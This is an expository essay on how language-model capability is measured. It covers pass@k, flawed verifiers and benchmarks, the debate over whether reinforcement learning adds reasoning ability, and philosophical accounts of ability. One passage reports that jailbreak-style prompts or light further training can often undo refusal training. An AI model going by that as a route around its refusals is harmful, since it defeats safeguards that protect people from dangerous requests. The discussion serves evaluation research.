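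Later results also show that a single-attempt score is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models arithmetic problems 32 times each, and similar first-attempt accuracies went with very different shares of problems solved at least once. They also paired unrelated mathematics problems and required both answers to be right in the same run. Average success across eight models rose from 8.2% with one run to 33.3% with the largest number tried (128 for most models), although the sampling settings were not the same throughout.

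Repeated sampling works less well on long tasks because a single attempt must get every part right. Suppose a task has two independent parts, and a model gets each right 30% of the time. With ten attempts at each part separately, the model would solve both with probability 94%. With ten attempts at the whole task, it would succeed at least once with probability 61%, because an attempt that gets only one part right fails. Saving the finished part would help, but only if there is a way to check that it is correct.

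### Finding the success

Increasing the number of attempts, k, gives the user more answers to choose from but doesn't improve the model, whose chance of success on each attempt, p, stays the same. On problems from the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But someone still has to pick an answer. They tried majority voting and a separate model that scored each answer, and the largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting won't choose a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because wrong answers appear more often.

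A rare success may also be luck. A program that guesses a random whole number from 0 to 999 will almost certainly hit any given answer in that range within 10,000 tries, even though it can't do mathematics. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school problems. More than 90% were valid. This suggests that luck explains few of Llama's correct answers on these fairly easy problems, but it doesn't show how much luck contributed to the rise of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, from 0.27% to 57% on the harder MATH problems.

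A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. With a good one, a user can get the success rate that pass@k measures by sampling up to k answers and returning the first one the verifier accepts. A proof checker is close to ideal. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter how many bad proofs came before.

Unit tests can pass incorrect programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a task in which a function has to return the positive numbers from a list. One generated program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

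A small calculation shows what such errors do. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program but also 5% of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the tests accept a correct program with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Whenever the sampling stops, the accepted program is correct with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045) = 69%.

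The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program, perfect verifier | Correct program, these tests | Wrong program accepted, these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 69% | 31% |

Even with unlimited attempts, this model can't match a better one that gets 75% right on the first attempt. The ceiling is lower for weaker models. At p = 0.01, with the same tests, only 17% of accepted programs would be correct. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tasks that a model solves step by step. More retries make the model more likely to get a step accepted, but they don't make an accepted step more likely to be right.

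Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to check whether programs were actually correct. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the original tests, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many times they tried. Scoring with the original tests alone would have hidden this, because every wrong program that passed the verifier would also have been scored as correct.

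They also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and giving no program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with computation treated as free. On a single task with a fixed p, either every further attempt would be worth making or none would, so the limit on worthwhile attempts comes from the mix of tasks. Easy tasks get a correct program early, and later attempts go to harder ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the rate of false acceptances rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

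### When the tests are wrong

A verifier can also reject correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, since a user can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer. They note that a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but are not sure that this happens in practice.

Benchmarks come uncomfortably close. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for the competitive programming problems on solutions that the benchmark itself lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these failed. Some problems allow several right answers, while the tests demand a particular one. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the tasks had tests that gave different results when run again on the same code. Repeated sampling interacts badly with both faults, because with enough attempts a model may happen on the output that the tests want, or have a lucky run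 of the tests. (Removing the unstable tasks from SWE-bench Lite did not change the overall picture.)

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be more dependable, with 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks are probably less flawed, since OpenAI chose to audit ones that models were failing. But the audited tasks matter most to anyone using failures as evidence of what models can't do.

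The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This makes successes hard to interpret too, because a model that passes an unfair test may be remembering the original fix. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its success criterion no longer matched the task people thought they were measuring.

### Who can use one success in k

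Pass@k best suits a user who can generate drafts cheaply and check them easily, such as the developer with tests for the Paginator repair or a mathematician with a proof checker. Retrying can also save money. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues made five attempts at each SWE-bench Lite task with the DeepSeek model for $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the tasks at least once. One attempt at each task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. Researchers also use pass@k with large k to study whether training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

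The saving depends on having the tests, though. SWE-bench's tests come from people who already knew the fix. A developer with a new bug report usually has no such tests, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that human-written ones are rarely available in practice. A model could write the tests, but its mistakes could then affect the verifier.

Many users see only one answer. Chen and colleagues raised this problem, since an autocomplete tool that showed a programmer 100 suggestions would be useless. They tested a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single program and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 programs. It solved 44.5% when they ran no tests and picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. A user who could not check the programs would therefore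 miss most of the gain from generating 100.

For a user who has to read each program to see whether it works, pass@1 is the relevant number, and a high pass@100 may be misleading. On the letter-rotation task, where each program Codex wrote had a 0.005 probability of being correct, such a user would have to read 200 programs on average to find one that worked. Writing the function by hand would usually be quicker.

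## Reasoning models: whether training adds ability or only makes success more frequent

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, the program scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This usually raises pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt. Pass@1 may rise because the model has learned to solve questions it couldn't solve before, or only because it succeeds more often on questions it already solved occasionally. Pass@k with a large k seems like a way to tell these apart, because it gives nearly full credit for a question the model solves only occasionally.

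### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, comparing each base model, before reinforcement learning, with a trained version. They used six benchmarks, with k up to 128 on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME problems, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at the smallest k but was behind at the largest. The curves also crossed on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

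Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others as the training went on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the success rate on one attempt nearly tripled, but the model lost about 43 of the problems it could solve within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and adds no new ways of reasoning. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

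Their lists of solved problems support the first half of that conclusion. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed. Training increased both the number of problems with a p near 1 and the number with no successes at all.

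The evidence that the trained model doesn't reason in new ways is weaker. Yue and colleagues found that the base model assigned about the same probability to the trained model's answers as to its own more typical answers, but they measured this on only two problems.

The base model also overtakes the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the 821 problems, three of the trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at k = 256. All six were still slightly ahead on MATH500, an easier set. The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model. Dragoi and colleagues cite later work in which the range of solvable problems grew in some subjects and shrank in others.

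The method can detect when training adds ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by *distillation*, which means training on chains of reasoning written by a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's at every k.

### Lucky answers

Some of the successes at large k may be lucky guesses, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments with thousands of attempts. Dragoi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems from OMEGA, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics. The test set has only 30 different correct answers. The model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 attempts at each problem, but a program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in just 128 attempts (1 − (29/30)¹²⁸).

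AIME's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would be expected to find the right answer to 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model solved. A language model's wrong answers are not spread evenly across that range, but a base model's answers are more varied than a trained model's, so it finds more right answers by luck. That could make the curves cross even if the two models reasoned equally well.

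Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing could explain the base models' results. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the other 18 looked similar. They also read the chains of reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a p below 5%. On the remaining AIME problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had one for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. Six AIME problems are too few to settle much. The programming results are better evidence, because a random guess almost never passes a set of unit tests, and the curves crossed there too. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores without explaining the whole effect.

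It is also hard to say when a chain of reasoning is valid. Yue and colleagues print two chains from the base model as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model has to work out how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It finds the right equation, but then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it gets the right answer, 73.

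In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). As Dragoi and colleagues describe it, the measure counts a run as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct, and Wen and colleagues argue that the apparent loss of ability is an artefact of ordinary pass@k. The measure removes lucky guesses, but someone has to grade the reasoning. Graders could reasonably disagree about the town problem, since one might pass it for the method while another might fail it for the arithmetic.

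### Asking for a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues' remedy, Cover@τ, does not assess the reasoning. It measures the share of tasks on which the model's probability of success, p, is at least τ. A model that guesses the right answer to a task 1 time in 30 gets credit for it at τ = 0.03 but not at τ = 0.2.

Pass@k turns out to be an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. For one task with success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs can be written as an integral,

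1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ.

The task contributes to this integral at exactly those thresholds τ that its p reaches. Averaging over tasks therefore gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ.

The factor k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ is the weight given to each threshold τ. At k = 1 all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 10, 65% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1. At k = 256, 92% falls on thresholds below 0.01, so pass@256 depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model solves at least once in a few hundred runs.

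Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of OMEGA problem, then tested it on problems that differed systematically from the training ones. The training algorithms included GRPO and PPO, which are standard, and KL-Cov, which is designed to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
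| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the problems reliably, but after training with KL-Cov it solved nearly a quarter of them at least 80% of the time. The choice of τ can also change which algorithm looks best. On a set of calculus problems, GRPO scored highest at τ = 0.2 (66.0% to KL-Cov's 62.0%), but KL-Cov scored highest at τ = 0.8 (56.3% to GRPO's 48.7%).

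These results are consistent with the crossing pass@k curves. Dragoi and colleagues prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So where two models' pass@k curves cross, their Cover@τ curves must cross too. On new versions of the probability problems, the untrained model did well at thresholds below 0.01 but had fallen far behind by 0.025. Both groups can agree that training replaces many rare successes with fewer dependable ones, but they disagree about whether a model "can solve" a problem that it solves once in several hundred runs.

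### How training could lose rare successes

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) suggests how the loss might happen. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each question, often eight, and updates the model based on how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. If all eight fail, their scores are the same, so the question contributes almost nothing to that update. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), all eight fail 92% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions change the same weights and may make the rare correct approach even rarer before training can reinforce it.

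Zhou therefore sorted 3,000 problems by the base model's p. The account predicts that losses will fall mainly on problems with a p between roughly 0.2% and 10%, which are hard to solve in eight attempts but usually solvable in 256. Over three training runs, pass@256 on these problems fell by an average of 39 points. Zhou also tried modifying the method to keep the model close to its base version on any question where eight base-model attempts all failed. With this modification, pass@256 on these problems barely changed, and pass@1 on a standard test set was higher than with ordinary GRPO (29.0% against 25.1%).

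If these results hold up, the usual training method causes the narrowing, and developers can fix it. But Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the 0.2% to 10% group and only 201 across all groups, and doesn't explain how both can be true. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so it isn't clear that this is an independent replication.

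### Agents that can search

The attempts discussed so far were each a single written response. An agent that uses tools can base each step on what it found in earlier ones, and Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that repeated short attempts can't substitute for this. They define PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds when each run is limited to T rounds of interaction. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

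Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions by searching ten paragraphs. "Comparison" questions need two separate facts, while "bridge" questions need one fact to look up the next, such as a question about the nationality of a film's director. The researchers trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200. They then ran every model 64 times on 100 new questions of each type.

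| Bridge questions, up to five searches | One attempt | At least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81% |
| Imitating experts | 27.4% | 73% |

Here the curves cross the other way, with the reinforcement-learning model starting slightly behind the original model and finishing ahead. It solves five questions that the original does not, and fails one that the original solves. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the original model lacked "at any sampling budget".

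That claim is too strong. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a p as high as 4.6%, so the original model might well solve some of the five new questions with more attempts. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time, though comparison questions also split five to one, which makes pure chance less likely. The study used one training run, and a version of the model saved shortly before the end solved 78% of the bridge questions within 64 attempts, one percentage point more than the original. The trained model also averaged 45.5 different search sequences per question, against 40.1 for the original. A higher sampling temperature might also have made the original model's searches more varied, but Zhai and colleagues used only one temperature.

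The number of searches mattered, but less than their argument implies. When limited to one search per attempt, the original model still answered 67% of bridge questions at least once in 64 attempts, although they describe these questions as impossible to answer with a single search. Presumably some searches returned the paragraph with the answer directly. Allowing five searches raised the share to 77%.

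Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain is also closer to Yue and colleagues' view than the paper's conclusion suggests. On the five new questions, the original model usually found the first fact but failed to use it properly in the next search. The trained model made nearly the same first searches but then copied the name it needed into the second. Zhai and colleagues describe this as shifting probability among strategies the model already had.

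### Long tasks made of short steps

Making each step of a long task more likely to succeed can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a task with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, this rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it now sometimes completes a task that it almost always failed before.

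To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of rules that no model could have seen. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so that ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single combinations, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five combinations.

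They also proposed defining ability by p. A task is in the "null" set, meaning the model can't do it, if p is below 0.023, and in the "feasible" set if p is at least 0.125. Tasks in between are transitional. The lower threshold, 3/128, comes from applying the rule of three to 128 failed runs. They chose the upper one, 1/8, so that eight runs produce an average of at least one success.

After training, 22.6% of the tasks that the models had previously failed in all 128 runs became feasible, with an average success rate of 60%. This is a much larger change than Zhai and colleagues found, and these problems are hard to solve by lucky guessing. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single steps that they had done well before training.

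Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, which fits if the ability is defined as solving five-step problems. If it is defined as combining two states, the same results can be described as the models becoming more reliable at something they could already do.

### Can a threshold be more than a convention?

The five studies draw the line in very different places.

| Study | What counts as solvable | Approximate p |
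|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | One success in up to 1,024 runs | 0.07% for an even chance |
| Zhou | More than a 40% chance of success in 256 runs | 0.2% |
| Zhai and colleagues | One success in 64 runs | 1.1% for an even chance |
| Wang and colleagues | p of at least 1/8 | 12.5% |
| Dragoi and colleagues | Any stated τ, with results for two | 20% and 80% |

These choices can change the conclusion. With the five-step task above, where p is 0.24%, a tester who makes 1,024 runs has a 92% chance of seeing a success and concluding that the model can do it, while one who makes 64 runs has an 86% chance of seeing none. Even a model that succeeds at the 12.5% threshold rate fails all eight runs about a third of the time when it is run eight times. Zhou says his cut-offs "are not fundamental constants".

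Zhai and colleagues formally define a problem as within an agent's ability if p is above zero. By this definition, a language model can do nearly everything, because it gives every token some probability, however small, and so has some chance of writing any answer that fits within its length limit. Many samplers cut off the least likely tokens, which can make p exactly zero, but then what the model can do depends on a sampler setting.

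The success rate of random guessing is a better-justified threshold because the task determines it, though it only sets a minimum. A p no higher than this rate is no evidence of ability. The rate is about 3% on the OMEGA probability problems, 0.1% on AIME and practically zero for a long program.

A user's costs can set a higher threshold. If running and checking an attempt costs 10 cents and a solution is worth $50, another attempt is worth making when p is above 0.2%. That threshold is well founded, but it is specific to the user and would change with the price.

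The choice of threshold would also matter less if success probabilities clustered near 0 and near 1, because any threshold between the clusters would sort the tasks the same way. Training seems to move success probabilities toward this pattern. In Dragoi and colleagues' results, raising the threshold τ from 0.2 to 0.8 removes 93% of the tasks credited to the base model but only 31% of those credited to the KL-Cov model. For base models, many tasks have success probabilities close to 0, with no obvious gap, so where to set the threshold remains a choice.

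A claim that training has added an ability therefore needs more than a success where there were none before. The rise in p should be large enough to cross any reasonable threshold, for instance from below 0.1% to above 50%. Showing that p is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs on each task, all of them failures. The tasks should be new to the model and hard to guess, and the base model should get a fair chance, with several temperatures and prompts. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, which probably lowered the models' pass@1. Testers should also rerun both models on the tasks that appear newly solvable, because the tasks the base model never solved will always include some it missed through bad luck. For Zhai and colleagues' five bridge questions, that would mean about 15,000 short runs of a small model.

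## A philosophical proposal: a model can do what it would reliably do if it tried

The dispute over reasoning models was partly about whether one success in several hundred attempts shows that a model can solve a problem. Philosophers have long debated the same question about people. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Kenny (1976) described a poor darts player who throws wildly and happens to hit the bullseye. Kenny denied that this showed the player had the ability to hit it. Twenty years earlier, J. L. Austin had described the opposite case, a good golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses. Austin insisted that the golfer could have holed it.

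"Can" has at least two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet, so she has the *general* ability to serve but not the *specific* ability to serve right now. "This model can fix Python bugs" is a claim about general ability, while whether Qwen3-32B could have repaired the Paginator on the run where it put the code in the wrong place is a question about specific ability. The philosophical dispute is mostly about single occasions. Everyone agrees, as Mandelkern notes in *Chance, Ability, and Control* (2024), that doing something once doesn't prove a general ability.

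### Possibility, trying and rates of success

On one account, a person can do something if doing it is possible given certain facts about her and her surroundings. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, calls this possibilism. It explains why a tennis player with a broken wrist can play in one sense but not in another. Playing is possible given her basic physique, but not given the state of her wrist.

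But possibility is a very weak requirement. Mandelkern imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Nothing about her arm or the dartboard rules out a hit on her next throw, so possibilism makes "Susie can hit the bullseye on this throw" plainly true, which most people hesitate to say. A possibilist can reply that denying it sounds worse, since it is odd to say that Susie might try and succeed but can't do it. That is a fair point about a single throw, but it doesn't help with general ability. Possibility has no degrees, so possibilism treats Susie and a champion as equally able.

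Kenny also argued that "can" and "possible" follow different logical rules. Suppose Alice is about to draw a card from a shuffled, face-down pack. If it is possible that she will draw a red or black card, then it is possible that she will draw a red one or possible that she will draw a black one. She can draw a card that is red or black, but Kenny held that she can neither draw a red one nor draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour. Similarly, a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random will always give one of the two answers, and will be right half the time, but nobody would say that it can answer the questions.

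The *conditional analysis*, which goes back to David Hume in 1748 and G. E. Moore in 1912, says that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. This fits Susie better, since it is very doubtful that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. But Austin's golfer tried and missed. Also, some people would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. For example, someone with a severe phobia of blood might be unable even to start bandaging a wound.

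Some philosophers reply that an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying. A disposition doesn't always show itself, just as a fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile though it won't break when dropped. The golfer can therefore have the ability even though he tried and failed. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this reply keeps some of the conditional analysis's problems. The phobia is presumably one of them, because a person whose phobia stops her from trying may still be disposed to succeed if she tries.

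Jaster replaces the single conditional with a rate. On her account, a person can do something if she does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. In the notation of probability, this is roughly

P(success | trying) ≥ τ,

where the context determines the threshold τ and which situations are relevant. The golfer qualifies because he holes nearly all his short putts. Susie, at one in a thousand, does not. There are infinitely many possible situations, so the proportion depends on how much weight each kind gets, just as a model's average score depends on the mix of tasks in the test.

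Mandelkern objects to any threshold for ability on a single occasion. Suppose Ginger makes 10% of her free throws in basketball and is about to take one. Most people say there is a 10% chance that she can make it. If ability required a high success rate, the right answer would be that she definitely can't. Mandelkern considers and rejects the explanation that people are answering an easier question, whether she *will* make it. Jaster's account can still be right about general ability, which is what most capability claims are about. If a language model succeeds at a task with probability p when it tries, then on Mandelkern's view p is also the probability that it can do the task on this run, while a claim that it can do the task in general needs a threshold.

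A single success rate can also hide the distinction Kikkert draws, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, between control over the outcome in given circumstances and availability of the act across different circumstances. A model that solves a kind of problem 99% of the time with one exact prompt, and never with any other, has plenty of control but little availability. A model that solves it 60% of the time however the user words the prompt has less control but more availability. A test that used many prompts could give the first model the lower score, although it would be the better choice for a company that always sends that one prompt.

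### Queries, conditions and the edge of the model

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to language models. In brief, they propose that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and define it separately, without assuming that a language model has intentions.

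The proposal's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell genuine Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An examiner shows him some vases and checks his verdicts. Each vase is a *query*, and a correct verdict is the condition for success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success means an output of 57. The queries have to suit the ability being tested. The examiner would learn little about Kevin's ability to judge Ming vases by showing him Yuan dynasty vases, unless the two kinds are similar. Likewise, a model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies should be tested mostly on those.

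Everything else about the test belongs to the *background conditions*, which for a model are close to what we have called the set-up. For Kevin, they include the lighting, the time he gets and whether he may pick up the vases. For a language model, they include the sampling settings and the prompting strategy, the rule that turns a query into an input. One such rule turns the pair 23 and 34 into the question "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin allow any rule, which causes trouble later.

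They define the model as only the function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for each possible next token. They treat even the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as a background condition. They call this boundary largely conventional, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use a broader boundary for agents, defining an agentic LLM as a language model plus its harness.

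The choice affects how to interpret GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. If the harness is a background condition, 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do, and the Standard harness was an unfavorable test condition, like poor lighting. If it is part of the system, ARC Prize tested two systems with different abilities. Harding and Sharadin would say that very complex surrounding software creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be.

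### What success has to show

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of capability. One is reliability, which they illustrate with an imaginary model called UNIFORM. It ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM therefore has some chance of producing any text that a language model produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of any particular ten-token answer is 10⁻⁵⁰. If any probability p above zero were enough for a capability, as in Zhai and colleagues' formal definition, UNIFORM would count as able to prove theorems and write working software. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it has very few abilities.

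The next requirement is a distinction between *competence* and *performance*, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases when someone dims the lights. Similarly, a language model may fail with one prompt and succeed after the user adds worked examples or asks it to reason in steps. Its weights haven't changed, so Harding and Sharadin say that the prompt changed its performance and not its capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also separates single failures from capability, which it defines as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It says a capable model might fail one item because of, for example, ambiguous wording or an error in the software that reads its answer.

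*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to a well-known failure. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. The paper compares this to a limit of perception. On Harding and Sharadin's account, if the same model counts correctly when a user puts spaces between the letters, it can count letters. A user who types the word normally still gets the wrong answer, and Harding and Sharadin cover this case with a narrower notion, ability in a particular deployment.

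Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the worn ones in this collection all happen to be forgeries. Language models have done both. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another but relied heavily on shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared most of their words. A model that used only this shortcut would accept that "the dog bit the man" implies "the man bit the dog". They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

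A high success rate therefore doesn't rule out coincidence. Wang and colleagues count a task as feasible when p is at least 1/8, and they say this threshold separates stable capability from lucky guesses and ensures that the model has the features needed to solve the task. But random guessing on a yes-or-no question has a p of 1/2, and a memorised answer can have a p of 1.

### Why "some set-up or other" is not enough

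Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers work with a simple definition, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This definition handles both UNIFORM and poor prompts. It fails when a model gets the right answer by coincidence, as with their prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" has given the right sum, but this is no evidence that it can add.

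That prompt works for only one total, but a tester could write a program that calculates each sum and puts the answer into the prompt. The prompt for 24 + 34, for example, would include an instruction to output 58. The model would then get every sum right. By the simple definition, any model that can copy a number can therefore add, and it can also do any other task for which the tester already knows the answers.

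They therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across queries when the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. They call output that is best explained this way "trying". They test for trying by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when only the wording changes. The table gives the expected results for three prompts.

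| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 | Adding |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | Repeating a number |
| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Varies at random | Varies at random | Picking a number |

An output can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a model that always adds correctly but then reports a total that is one too high would count as trying to add and failing.

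The evaluation procedure follows from the definition:

1. Decide what counts as success and prepare many queries.
2. Run them in several different set-ups.
3. Using a test fixed in advance, discard every output that was not directed at the task.
4. Work out the success rate among the outputs that remain.
5. If that rate is high enough in at least one set-up, the model can do the task.

The discarding matters most when a model refuses. Suppose a model gets 1,000 chemistry questions, refuses 600, and answers 360 of the other 400 correctly. Its plain success rate is 36%, but its rate when it tries is 90%. In general,

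p = t·r + (1 − t)·g,

where t is the share of runs in which the model tries, r is its success rate on those runs, and g is its rate of coincidental success on the rest. Harding and Sharadin use this separation to explain training on human ratings of a model's answers, which developers use to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. They argue that it mostly lowers t and leaves r alone, since prompts designed to get round the refusals, or a little further training, can often bring the behaviour back. Worked examples in a prompt may also raise t, by making clear what the task is, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises r.

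### Does "trying" add anything to a success rate?

For a task with one right answer per question, the test for trying is often redundant. A model that correctly answers both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34 has changed its output when the question changed. If it is also right when the tester rewords each question, it has kept its output the same when it should. So a model that is reliably right on new questions in varied wordings also passes the test for trying, provided that the prompts don't contain the answers. Careful testers already ban such prompts and look for memorised questions. They also work on *elicitation*, the search for prompts, tools or further training that bring out a model's best performance.

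Jaster's book suggests a way to define ability without trying. For abilities that involve no intention, such as digesting food, she replaces the intention with a trigger, such as having eaten. For a language model, the trigger could be a genuine request to do the task. "Whatever I ask, output 57" isn't a request to add, so success in response to it wouldn't count. The measure would then be the success rate over suitable requests, which is p for a family of tasks. But this version would count refusals as failures and memorised answers as successes.

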